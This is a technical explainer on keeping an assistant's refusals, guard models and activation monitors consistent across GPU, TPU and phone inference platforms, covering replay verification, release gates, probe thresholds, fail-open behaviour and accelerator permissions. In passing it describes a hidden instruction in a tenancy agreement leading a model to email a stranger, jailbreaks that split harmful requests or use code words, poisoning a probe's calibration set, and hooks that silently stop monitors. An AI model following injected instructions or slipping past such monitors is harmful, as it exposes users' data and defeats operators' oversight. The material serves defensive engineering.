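Where two platforms can't match exactly, engineers usually compare their outputs and accept small differences. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) tested how many faults such a comparison would catch. The study concerns full INT8 computation, in which the chip multiplies whole numbers and adds them up exactly, so the order of additions makes no difference as long as the total fits in 32 bits. Differences can arise only in the output stage, where the kernel multiplies each total by two scale factors, one for the token and one for the weights, and rounds the result to BF16.

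vLLM can use either of two kernels for this work, CUTLASS or Triton. On Qwen3 1.7B they gave identical outputs for only eight of 196 layers, and the resulting texts differed on all eight test prompts. Chen had earlier written seven checks for deciding whether two such kernels are interchangeable. They covered, for example, whether both kernels received the same numbers, whether the integer totals matched, and whether the outputs differed by no more than one BF16 step. But Chen had run the checks only on kernels believed to be correct, so nobody knew whether they would catch a bad one.

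Chen recorded the inputs to all 196 layers and deliberately added faults. The faults came from nine families and, where the distinction applied, affected a single output, 1% of outputs or all of them. With two kinds of scale factor, this made 8,232 test cases. One family was a dummy that changed nothing, and it never set off a check.

The checks reliably caught gross errors. They flagged every case in which the two kernels received different inputs, which could make outputs differ by tens of thousands of steps. Five other families of faults were subtle mistakes in the output stage, such as rounding a scale factor too early or rounding twice. Four of these passed every check in all 4,704 of their cases, even when the fault applied to every output.

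Changing the tolerance would not have helped. Each of these faults moved an output by at most one BF16 step. Two correct kernels can also differ by one step, so a tolerance that accepts both of them accepts the faults too. One of Chen's "faults" only multiplies the scale factors in a different order, which Chen elsewhere treats as legitimate.

The study did not test whether such small faults affect refusals. Kaya's finding that the pattern of rounding errors can change refusals gives some reason for concern, because a kernel that always rounds towards zero also makes patterned errors, but the effect may not be as large.

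*Power-of-two scales.* Chen removes the need for a tolerance by making every scale factor a power of two. Within the normal range, multiplying a binary number by 2, 4 or ¼ changes its exponent and causes no rounding, just as multiplying a decimal number by 10 or 100 moves the decimal point and leaves the digits alone. Two correct kernels can therefore multiply in either order and reach the same number before the final rounding. Their outputs must then be equal, so any difference reveals a fault. With these scales, two of the subtle faults had no effect, and the comparison caught a third, which rounded towards zero, whenever it changed an output.

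The operator has to quantise the original weights again for the new scale factors. Chen had previously changed only the stored factors, which left them mismatched with the weights and raised perplexity by 157%. With proper requantisation the cost was small:

| Model | Change in perplexity | Layers that match exactly, before and after | Prompts with identical text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
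| Qwen3 1.7B | +0.32% | 8 and 196 of 196 | 0 and 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.28% | 10 and 252 of 252 | 0 and 8 of 8 |
| Qwen3 14B | +0.48% | not measured | 0 and 8 of 8 |

Only the increase for the 14B model is clearly distinguishable from chance. Exact integer sums should come out the same on any correct chip, so this approach might also help a GPU match a TPU or a phone's NPU. Chen's evidence doesn't cover those cases. It comes from a single-author preprint that tested one family of models and one pair of kernels on one model of GPU, NVIDIA's RTX 4090. After a trial run, Chen corrected three of the 77 predictions used to score the checks. All three corrections favoured the checks, and Chen disclosed them. Perplexity can stay steady while refusals change, so an operator that adopted these scales would have to repeat its refusal tests on the new file.

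### Replaying a platform's answers

Comparing kernels requires access to each layer's inputs and outputs, but another method needs only the finished text, the model's weights and the sampling settings. The simplest version of this method, running the prompt again and checking for the same answer, fails too often. Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites this result as a reason to measure how far an answer departs from a trusted run instead of requiring an exact match.

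Their main method, Token-DiFR, relies on how vLLM and many other engines choose words at random. The engine adds a random number to each token's score, scaled by the temperature, and picks the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same seed can reproduce them. To check the TPU platform against the GPU platform, an operator would proceed as follows:

1. The TPU platform answers a prompt with a known seed.
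2. The GPU platform reads the prompt and the finished answer in one pass and computes the scores for every position. This is several times faster than writing the answer again.
3. It adds the same random numbers and finds the token it would have chosen at each position, given the TPU's text up to there.
4. If the two choices match, the position gets a gap of zero. Otherwise the gap is the difference between the two tokens' totals on the GPU platform.
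5. The operator caps extreme gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with results from platforms that it knows to be correct.

Suppose the TPU platform wrote "Sure", but on the GPU platform "Sure" has a total of 6.19 and "Sorry" has 6.20. Rounding could easily explain the gap of 0.01. If "Sure" had a total of only 3.20, the gap would be 3, which rounding would be unlikely to explain. Step 3 always starts from the text the TPU wrote, so one flipped token doesn't spoil the rest of the comparison.

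Karvonen and colleagues tried this on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between correct platforms. The average gap revealed 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens. Given one batch from a quantised copy and one from a correct platform, the method ranked them correctly more than 99.9% of the time. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, which was storing the intermediate results for earlier text in an 8-bit format. The method also detected wrong seeds and, on the two smaller models, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 and a simulated bug that picked a token at random 1% of the time.

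The method worked less well when the correct runs varied. For Qwen3 30B, the researchers pooled runs from A100 and H200 GPUs to define normal behaviour. With this wider range, the average gap no longer revealed the small change in temperature or the milder version of the bug. Focusing on the few largest gaps made the bug detectable again, with 10,000 tokens. On this model, Hugging Face's engine differed from vLLM by as much as the 8-bit format did, and the researchers left it out of the normal range. An operator must likewise decide which differences on its TPU platform to count as normal, because if it accepts everything a TPU does, it will also accept a faulty compiler.

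A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal numbers. The platform compresses these numbers into a short fingerprint at each token, and the trusted machine computes its own fingerprint and measures the distance between the two. This detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. The method needs an engine that can record fingerprints. It also can't show that the platform chose its tokens properly, because the platform could compute valid fingerprints for any text.

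Karvonen and colleagues also used Token-DiFR to test five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each one 2,000 prompts at a temperature of zero, which needs no shared seed. Two of the companies, Groq and Cerebras, design their own chips, so the results give some evidence across vendors. Groq's answers matched the researchers' BF16 run on NVIDIA hardware more closely than an NVIDIA run in the 8-bit format did, so a different chip doesn't have to mean very different answers. Cerebras's answers differed more, but the company used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the gap. These results apply to one small model, and Groq had missed Moonshot's threshold for agreement on tool calls with Kimi K2 0905.

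Replay can also run continuously on live traffic. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a separate server that checks replies for stolen model weights hidden in them, which they note would also flag software bugs. But replay measures only whether a platform ran the intended model properly, so a harmful answer gets a perfect score if the reference would have given it too.

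### A release gate for the assistant

A release gate combines these methods into a conformance test that a platform must pass before it serves customers. Suppose the operator has completed its safety evaluation on the GPU cluster and wants to open the TPU platform, using the GPU platform as the reference. The operator sets its limits before running the test. The limits below are examples, and an assistant with access to more dangerous tools would need stricter ones.

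| Test | What the operator compares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The tokens that reach the model, and all sampling settings | No difference |
| Replay | 10,000 tokens of TPU answers, scored on the GPU platform | Average gap below that of a GPU run with the 8-bit format for stored results |
| Harmful prompts | Refusals on the same 1,700 prompts | 90% interval for the difference within ±1 point |
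| Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | Refusals on the same 1,700 prompts | 90% interval for the difference within ±1 point |
| Guard model | Verdicts on the same 10,000 requests | At most 0.5% differ |
| Guard model under peak load | Requests that get no verdict in time | At most 1 in 10,000 |

The first test compares the input tokens on each platform, because this takes little effort and can save days of work. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date into the prompt. When their test runs extended past midnight, up to 37.6% of problems seemed to diverge between GPUs, and the difference disappeared once they fixed the date. The comparison would also expose an extra start marker or a missing instruction.

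*Safety prompts.* Suppose the platforms disagree on 34 of 1,700 shared prompts, and the TPU platform complies in 20 of those 34. Its compliance rate is then 0.35 percentage points higher than the GPU platform's, with a 90% interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, which passes. If it complied in 24 of the 34, the difference would be 0.8 points, with an interval from about 0.3 to 1.4, which fails. Either way, someone should read all 34 pairs of answers, because a single new answer that gives real help with a serious crime may justify stopping the release, whatever the interval.

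The test prompts should go through the same gateway and batching as customer requests, so that the test can also catch a routing fault like Anthropic's.

The operator should record the guard model's scores as well as its verdicts. If 20 of 10,000 verdicts differ between platforms, the true rate is very likely below 0.3%, which is within the 0.5% limit. The scores show how much further the platforms can diverge before they reach that limit. With the density of 0.2 near the threshold from the earlier example, an average shift of 0.025 would reach it. The scores also show which platform is more lenient. If the TPU platform scores nearly every borderline request slightly lower, the guard model is more lenient there, and the operator can look for one cause instead of reading each changed verdict.

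Before relying on the gate, the operator should introduce faults on purpose and see whether the right test catches each one. It could load a 4-bit copy on the TPU platform, remove a line from the assistant's instructions, or delay the guard model. This step is needed because, in Chen's experience, checks that had only been run on good kernels missed four kinds of fault.

When the TPU platform fails the test, it stays closed while engineers look for the cause. They start with prompts and settings, which have produced larger gaps than rounding has. Rerunning the same test until it passes would defeat its purpose, because a platform just outside the limit will eventually pass by chance.

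A new driver, compiler or engine can change the arithmetic even if the model stays the same, so the platform has to pass its checks again after each update. The operator should compare the updated platform with the original reference results, not only with the version it replaces. Otherwise, five updates could each pass while making the assistant 0.4 points more compliant, for a total of two points. The operator should check the reference platform the same way, since its own drivers and engine change too. Between updates, replaying a few thousand tokens from live traffic each day can catch faults that appear only under load.

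The quantised phone model can't pass the replay test against a BF16 reference, because replay detects changes such as 4-bit quantisation. The operator needs two comparisons instead. The first uses paired safety prompts to test whether the INT4 file refuses as reliably as the four-billion-weight model in BF16. The second uses replay against the same INT4 file on a trusted machine to test whether a particular phone's chip and software run that file correctly. Phones differ in their NPUs and drivers, so the operator has to repeat the second comparison for each type of phone it supports.

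## Where to place a safety check so that every platform applies it

A release gate has less to compare if the GPU and TPU platforms share a check instead of each running its own. An operator can put a check in five main places:

| Place | What it judges | What it misses | Delay | What can alter or disable it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's trained refusals | The whole conversation | Successful jailbreaks, and rules the developer never trained for | None | Rounding, quantisation, engine defaults |
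| Guard model at a shared gateway | The text of requests and answers | Traffic that takes another route, and some disguised text | The guard's running time plus a network trip | Overload, or an update to the guard |
| Guard model beside each engine | The same text | Some disguised text | The guard's running time | Any difference in kernels, number format or load |
| Activation monitor inside the engine | The model's internal numbers | Harm that leaves no clear trace in those numbers | Very short | New kernels, compiled graphs, changed precision or weights |
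| Gate on tool calls | The proposed action and its details | Harmful text that needs no tool | Almost none for a rule, longer if a person must confirm | A second route to the same tool |

Trained refusals cover every request by default, but Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Security Modules* that an operator that wants to add its own restriction would have to train the model further. A guard model works independently of the main model and is easier to update.

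The tool gate is the easiest check to make identical across platforms. Suppose the customer's tenancy agreement contains a hidden instruction to send a copy to a stranger. The model might follow it on the TPU platform and ignore it on the GPU platform. A gate that allows emails only to addresses the user has typed or saved would block the message on either platform, because comparing two strings of text gives the same result on any hardware. The gate belongs in the code that carries out the call, so that no call can bypass it. Detecting a threat in the email's text still takes a guard model or a person, because the gate checks only the address.

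Some tool gates rely on a model's judgement, so they can vary with the platform. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), an IBM plug-in for reading a model's internal numbers, includes a probe that estimates whether the model's next action will follow an instruction planted in a tool's result.

### The case for one shared gateway

A guard model at a shared gateway can give a request the same verdict whichever chip processes it. This works only if all traffic passes through the gateway, the guard can judge requests from text alone, the guard runs on one fixed platform, and the gateway refuses requests when the guard fails.

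The offline phone needs its own check, and other traffic often has routes that bypass the gateway. An engineer may call a TPU server directly during a test, or a batch job may read its prompts from a file. The operator can close both routes by configuring the engines to accept connections only from the gateway, then test each route to confirm that the engine rejects the request.

A check on text can also miss harmful content if it judges the request and the answer separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers exploited this in an earlier Anthropic system. They scattered a harmful request among harmless material, or got the model to answer in code words that meant little without the question. Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request. A gateway can do the same because it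 handles both, but it has to check the answer as the engine generates it or hold it back until it is complete.

In Anthropic's tests, a high-risk vulnerability was an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries to the earlier system and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. If the two systems were equally strong, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in four. A later version that also read requests and answers together had five in 569,000, almost the same rate as the exchange classifier. This similar result makes the improvement more credible.

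Keeping the guard on one platform may be difficult, because its GPUs may run out of capacity or a customer's data may have to stay in a region that has only TPUs. But a guard needs much less hardware than the assistant, particularly if it works in two stages. In Anthropic's two-stage version, a small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a model roughly three times as expensive, which made the final decision. Per request, the two stages together cost about 43% of what the larger model would cost alone (0.33 + 0.10). The operator could keep the second stage on one kind of GPU and run the first on several platforms. The first stage would need a low threshold for flagging requests, because nothing checks the traffic that it clears. Small differences between platforms would then mostly affect which harmless requests went to the second stage.

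The last condition makes the gateway a single point of failure, because if it refuses every request when its guard stops, one fault shuts down both the GPU and TPU platforms. Spare copies of the guard on the same kind of GPU reduce this risk, but a faulty update could still disable all of them. An operator can limit this by updating one copy at a time.

With these precautions, the gateway is the best place for the main text check in the data centre. The operator does not have to make two guards agree, and the check works even with a closed engine.

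### How an activation monitor works

As the model processes a token, each layer passes a list of numbers, the vector h, to the next. The simplest activation monitor is a linear probe, which computes

score = w·h + b

The probe multiplies each number in h by a matching weight in w, then adds up the products and a constant b to get a score. If the score reaches a threshold T, the monitor flags the request. Suppose h is (2, −1, 0.5), w is (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b is −0.6. The score is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.6 = 0.5, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.4 would flag the request. A real h contains thousands of numbers, and developers find w and b by training the probe on labelled examples.

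The probe scores every token, and the monitor has to combine the scores. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind explain that an average over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. One of their designs uses the highest-scoring tokens instead. Cunningham and colleagues worried that a single odd token could get a harmless conversation flagged, so they trained their probe on averages over a sliding window of tokens.

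Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed h. For detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro used as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using a probe and sending only its uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. The work informed probes that Google has deployed in Gemini, but it did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

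Anthropic's safety checks have also come to need less compute. Its first system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the model's compute and raised the refusal rate on customer traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier system. The newest system uses a probe for the first stage and combines a probe with a separate classifier for the second. It uses a fortieth of the exchange classifier's compute and flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

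If 23.7% is a fair starting point, these ratios imply an overhead of about 7% for the two-stage system without probes and 1% with them. Overhead falls because part of the check moves into the engine, where platforms differ most. An operator that keeps the whole check at the gateway accepts more overhead so that the check depends less on the engine.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on one model, Qwen3 4B. They set probes inside vLLM against Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta that read the finished replies. A third model, WildGuard, judged what got through:

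| Check | Harmful replies released | Harmless prompts refused | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| Probes in the engine | 1.7% | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.5% | 3.3% | 10.2% |

The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a public test set. HarmBench's own classifier, which was stricter than WildGuard, rated 50.1% of replies as harmful without any check and 8.4% with the probes. The estimate of the remaining risk therefore depends on the classifier, but the probes clearly helped. The amount of harmful text released was lowest when both checks ran, which suggests that they catch partly different cases.

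### Getting the numbers out of the engine

An activation monitor that works in a research laboratory can fail in a fast serving engine. One reason is that a compiler may merge several operations into a single kernel. That kernel can keep an intermediate vector in the chip's small working memory and overwrite it without storing it where the monitor could read it.

Compiled graphs can also prevent a safety check from reading h. Researchers usually read h with a hook, a small Python function that runs whenever the model reaches a certain layer. But when vLLM serves customers, it typically replays CUDA graphs, the GPU operations it recorded at start-up. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) notes that during replay "the actual code is no longer executed", so the hook doesn't run. Customers would still get normal answers, so the operator might not notice. The same applies to AMD's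 GPUs, which have their own version of these recordings.

Ordinary hooks work if the operator switches the recordings off, but this slows the engine. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a monitor with a Python hook left the engine with only 35% to 49% of its usual throughput. Their own system, LMSM, makes the monitor part of the recording:

1. Before vLLM records the model's operations, LMSM adds one that copies h to a fixed place in the GPU's memory.
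2. The same operation writes down the number of the current step.
3. After each pass through the model, a small kernel checks that the step number is the expected one and updates the request's evidence. At the points set by the operator, it compares the score with the threshold.
4. If the step number is out of date, the copy did not run, and the customer gets a fixed refusal.

With this design, vLLM kept at least 96% of its throughput. The researchers then disabled the copying for 384 requests and dropped a single reading for another 32, and all 416 requests received the refusal.

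The monitor also has to match each score to the right customer. Requests change position in a batch as others finish, so a monitor that identifies requests by position can apply one customer's score to another customer's request. In a test without safeguards against this error, one version of the monitor released 878 replies it had previously refused.

LMSM supports only one version of vLLM and doesn't work with models split across several chips. It won't start with an unsupported configuration, which is safer than running without a monitor. Its copying operation is part of a GPU recording, so the TPU platform would need its own version. Managed platforms that return only text don't give access to h. An operator that doesn't control every engine should therefore treat activation monitors as an additional check on the platforms that support them.

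### A new platform may need a new threshold

Small numerical differences seldom change a probe's verdict on a prompt. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), Khatri trained 768 probes on three models and ran them with different batch sizes and number formats, which changed only 0.076% of verdicts on prompts. When Khatri varied only the batch size in BF16, 0.14% of the verdicts changed, compared with 2.1% of the models' first tokens. A probe's score is usually some distance from its yes-or-no threshold, while the model's top candidates for a token are more often nearly tied. Prompt monitors may therefore be less affected by numerical differences than trained refusals are, although many changes to a first token don't turn a refusal into compliance.

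Probes that read the model's answer varied more. By the twentieth token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between runs. The rate was 12.9% where the two runs had produced different text and 0.15% where the text matched. An operator comparing its GPU and TPU monitors should therefore test both on the same finished answers, to isolate the monitor, and also on the answers each platform generates, to see what customers would get.

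These probes detected sentiment and spam, and the tests used only NVIDIA GPUs. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive, because they have to handle harder cases with very few false alarms.

A number format can also disable a monitor completely. The largest number that FP16 can store is 65,504, and some of Gemma 3 4B's internal numbers exceeded it. At three of the four layers that Khatri recorded, every value became "not a number", an error code. In standard arithmetic, the test "is this score at least T?" is false for that code, so a monitor that blocks only when the answer is true would let every request through. The assistant's phone model is about the same size as Gemma 3 4B, so its monitor should treat an invalid score as a failed check.

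Quantisation seems to do little damage to a probe's ability to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The usual measure of this is AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models in BF16 and reused them after 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation. The median AUC fell by 0.002 to 0.006, depending on the type of quantisation, and no probe became unusable in 840 tests. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found changes of less than half a point on Qwen2.5 7B. Retraining the model did far more damage in Duan's study, where between 43% and 54% of probes, depending on the method, lost at least 0.05 of AUC.

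An old threshold can stop working even if the AUC barely changes. If every score rises by the same amount, the order of the prompts and the AUC stay the same, but more harmless prompts reach the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, using 18 comparisons of models before and after an update. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update. In the worst case, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although no probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058.

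If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the monitor flags a share of

1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1%. If the mean rises by 0.5, the same threshold flags 3.4%, and if it rises by 1.3, about 15%. Shire and Kim studied new versions of models, not changes in precision, so quantisation may cause smaller shifts. But an operator can't rule out a shift by looking at AUC.

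To fix this, the operator runs a stored set of harmless prompts on the new platform and sets T at the score that only 1% of them reach. This restored the intended rate in all nine cases in the first part of Shire and Kim's study. The GPU and TPU monitors may end up with different thresholds, and copying one threshold to both would make their decisions less alike. The stored set has to be large, since only ten of 1,000 prompts would reach the new threshold. It also has to resemble the operator's own traffic. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful when the threshold came from a different dataset.

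Correcting the false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee that the monitor still catches harmful prompts, so the operator needs to test it on those as well. The operator should also restrict who can edit the stored set. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the set with harmful prompts chosen to distort the result, the monitor caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

### When the guard gives no verdict

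When a request gets no verdict, a check that fails open lets it through, and one that fails closed refuses it. Suppose the operator runs a guard model beside each engine, and the gateway again waits 300 milliseconds for a verdict. A customer asks the assistant to search old emails for clues to where a former partner now lives. Both guards would score this request 0.96, above the threshold of 0.9.

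On the GPU platform, the guard returns its verdict after 120 milliseconds and the gateway blocks the request. The TPU platform is busy, and its guard takes 450 milliseconds.

If the gateway fails open, it passes the request to the assistant after waiting 300 milliseconds for the guard's verdict. The model may still refuse. If it doesn't, it calls the file search, which the tool gate allows because the emails belong to the customer. The gateway ignores the guard's verdict, which arrives 150 milliseconds after the timeout. The customer then gets help on the TPU platform that the GPU platform would have refused.

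If the gateway fails closed, it waits 300 milliseconds and then asks the customer to try again later. This keeps the former partner safe, but someone who asks for their own tenancy agreement at the same moment may get the same message.

If 1% of a million requests time out, as in the earlier example, and one request in 1,000 is harmful, failing open lets about ten harmful requests through unchecked, while failing closed turns away about 9,990 harmless ones. These averages can understate the risk of failing open, because a determined person can send the same request repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of timing out, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts goes unchecked is 63%.

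The operator can avoid much of this trade-off by starting the assistant and the guard together and holding back all text and tool calls until the verdict arrives. The customer then hardly notices a 450-millisecond verdict, because the assistant needs time to write its answer anyway. The gateway could wait two seconds for a verdict before refusing a request. If only one verdict in 10,000 took longer than that, the gateway would refuse 100 requests per million instead of 10,000. This approach wastes some computing on requests that the guard later blocks.

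Another option is to send late requests to the GPU platform's guard, but only if that guard has spare capacity. Otherwise the overload spreads to the GPU platform too.

An answer can lack a verdict even when nothing has broken. One of Zhang and colleagues' monitors gives its verdict after 64 tokens, so a shorter answer ends before the check. LMSM records this separately from a failure, and the operator decides in advance whether to release such answers. The same rule has to apply on the GPU and TPU platforms, because a guard that releases answers without a verdict on one platform and blocks them on the other gives different protection, even if its verdicts always match.

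## Permissions: who and what may use an accelerator

A safety check judges what a customer asks the assistant to do. It can't stop an engineer from copying the assistant's weights to another server and running them there with no checks at all. Preventing that takes permissions, of which there are four kinds:

- *Using a device.* A scheduler decides which program gets which accelerator, and the driver then gives the program access. One scheduler can manage every kind of chip in a data centre, but each driver comes from the chip's maker.
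- *Loading the weights.* The storage service checks who is asking for the file. The type of chip makes no difference, because this check happens before the weights reach it.
- *Calling the model.* The gateway checks the caller, and the GPU and TPU platforms can share one gateway.
- *Using tools and networks.* These permissions limit the model itself. The code that carries out a tool call enforces some of them, and network rules on the servers enforce the rest. Both work the same way with any chip.

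Only device access relies directly on the chip maker's software. But a flaw in that software can undermine the other permissions, because the weights and the customers' text are both in the accelerator's memory.

An operator should grant separate permissions for calling a model, loading its weights and accessing the GPUs it runs on. Customers need to call the model but not to load its weights, and a technician who maintains the GPUs needs access to them but not to the model.

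### One policy for the GPU and TPU platforms

A uniform design works in four steps:

1. *Identity.* Each workload, meaning a program that runs on the servers, gets an identity of its own. Google Cloud recommends short-lived credentials for this instead of permanent ones, which stay useful to a thief for longer.
2. *Policy.* The operator writes the rules once, in a language that the tools on every platform can use. One rule might allow the production assistant to load the 27-billion-weight model on any build that has passed the release gate.
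3. *Decision point.* A single service receives each question and answers yes or no. If the assistant asks to load the weights on TPU build 14, which passed the gate, the answer is yes. If it asks on build 15, which engineers are still testing, the answer is no.
4. *Enforcement points.* The storage service, scheduler, gateway and tool code each ask the decision point before they act, and block whatever it refuses.

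The decision point returns the same decisions for every chip. Enforcing them uniformly is harder, because a program that can reach the weights or the accelerator by another route can bypass a refusal.

The operator also has to decide what happens when the decision point is down. Refusing to load weights causes little disruption, because servers seldom load them, but refusing every customer's call would stop the service. The gateway can keep recent answers for a few minutes to use during an outage, but with a five-minute limit, a dismissed engineer could keep access for up to five minutes.

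Sharing a policy also means that one badly written rule exposes both platforms at once. NCC Group raised a similar concern about relying on identical software everywhere. When someone hid a backdoor in the compression tool XZ Utils in 2024, differences between versions of Linux helped limit the damage. But NCC Group also warned that repeating one policy in several incompatible products leads to inconsistencies. An operator can get most of the benefit of both approaches by writing one policy and applying each change to one platform first.

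### A job's path through a mixed cluster

Suppose the operator keeps GPU and TPU machines in one cluster managed by Kubernetes, open-source software that assigns programs to machines. An engineer submits a job to start another copy of the assistant. Kubernetes runs the job as a Pod, a group of one or more containers (packages that hold a program and the files it needs).

Kubernetes first checks whether the engineer's account may create Pods in that part of the cluster, called a namespace. Admission control then examines the job. Google Cloud recommends admitting only container images with a verified signature and also checking a signature on the weights. The operator can use the same step to reject any engine build that hasn't passed the release gate. These checks don't depend on the accelerator, so the same rules cover GPUs and TPUs.

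*Device allocation.* Kubernetes has two ways of assigning accelerators. With the older one, device plugins, each container asks for a number of devices of a certain type. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Resource Allocation* describes the newer one, which has been stable since version 1.35 and also lets jobs share devices and select them by their properties. It works as follows:

1. Each vendor's driver publishes a list of the devices it manages, with properties such as the model.
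2. An administrator defines classes of device, for instance "production GPUs".
3. The engineer's job includes a claim for a device from one of these classes. It can add conditions in the Common Expression Language, which is the same for all vendors.
4. The scheduler picks the first free device that fits, records it in the claim, and places the Pod on a machine that can reach the device.

Operators write conditions in the same language for every vendor's devices, but many of the names used in those conditions differ between vendors. In one example in the documentation, a GPU driver and a network card's driver publish the same fact under the names "numa" and "numaNode". Kubernetes keeps a list of standard names that drivers can use. Version 1.37 also has an experimental feature that translates between names when matching devices with each other, but it doesn't translate names in the conditions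 that select devices. An operator may therefore have to write the same condition once for each vendor.

A device class describes hardware, not people. The operator needs a separate admission rule to say which accounts may claim a production GPU.

Claims can also list alternatives, such as one large GPU or, if none is free, two smaller ones. Kubernetes chooses for each Pod separately, so copies of the assistant from a single job can end up on different hardware. Listing alternatives keeps the service running when one kind of chip is scarce, but each alternative must already have passed the release gate.

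An engineer can skip the scheduler by assigning a Pod directly to a machine. That alone doesn't get the Pod an accelerator, because Kubernetes' agent on the machine won't start the Pod until the scheduler has allocated and reserved the Pod's claim. However, a container with administrator rights over the whole machine may be able to open the accelerators without a claim. Admission control should reject such containers unless the job is a known maintenance task.

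After Kubernetes assigns the Pod to a machine, the agent has the vendor's driver prepare the device and attach it to the container. From then on, Kubernetes tracks which GPU the Pod has, but only the driver and the chip can prevent the Pod from reading another program's data on that GPU.

A guard model may need only part of a GPU. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one chip into parts with their own memory and processing units. NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share a GPU through a manager program. AMD's GPUs can also serve several virtual machines, using AMD's own driver. The scheduler can allocate each share as a separate device. If a claim specifies only an amount of memory, the job may get a share that is well or poorly separated from the others on the same GPU.

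None of these steps separates one customer from another. The assistant's engine runs under a single identity and may put 32 customers' requests in the same batch, so the engine has to keep those requests separate. Google Cloud also lists divided caches as the remedy when response times leak information between customers.

### How isolation differs between vendors

In January 2024, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed that on some GPUs one program could read data that another had left in the chip's memory. This was possible even when containers kept the two programs apart. The security company had tested 11 devices from seven vendors:

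| Vendor | Status in January 2024 | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Affected | Included in the A17 and M3 processors; the MacBook Air with an M2 still appeared vulnerable |
| AMD | Affected | An optional operating mode, available from May 2024 |
| Qualcomm | Affected | Firmware 2.07, for some devices |
| Imagination | Some GPUs affected, according to Google | Driver kit 23.3, from December 2023 |
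| NVIDIA and Arm | Not affected, according to the companies | None needed |
| Intel | No leak seen in the tests | None reported |

Researchers had found similar leaks in NVIDIA's GPUs years earlier, and Trail of Bits suggested that this may be why the company's chips passed. A vendor's good result may therefore reflect how often outsiders have examined its products. The tests covered only GPUs, so they provide no evidence about TPUs or the NPUs in phones. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, expected a full remedy to require chip makers, library authors, programmers and standards bodies to work together.

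AMD's remedy is a new mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears data between them, according to its *GPU Memory Leaks*. The mode is off by default and an administrator has to turn it on, so protection can differ even among AMD GPUs. AMD expects the mode to slow the GPU, depending on how many programs would otherwise have run in parallel.

The fixes also arrived at different times. AMD released a driver that separates virtual machines on its MI300X accelerator in May 2024, but didn't release the equivalent for the older MI210 until June 2025. In July 2025, it was still aiming to release a fix for some desktop cards on Windows that October. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* covers a similar flaw in registers, the small, fast stores inside the processor. The company again offers a mode that is off by default. Leftover data can also be a problem in a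 GPU's much larger global memory. *CVE-2024-36353* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists one such flaw with a severity of 6.5 out of 10.

### Flaws in drivers and container tools

Part of an accelerator's driver runs in the operating system's kernel, where a mistake can give a program far more access than the policy allows. In 2026 NVIDIA fixed 14 flaws in its GPU drivers and related software, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The most severe scored 8.8 out of 10. The UAE Cyber Security Council says this flaw is in the Linux driver and warns that a program might use it to gain higher privileges.

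NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to GPUs, has had two serious flaws in about a year. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) covers the first, from July 2025, whose technical impact the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated "total". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives the second a severity of 8.5 and says it might let an attacker run code, gain privileges and tamper with data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says versions up to 1.19.0 have the flaw and 1.19.1 fixes it. Flaws like these matter most on machines that several teams share, because a container allowed to use one GPU might gain control over more than that GPU.

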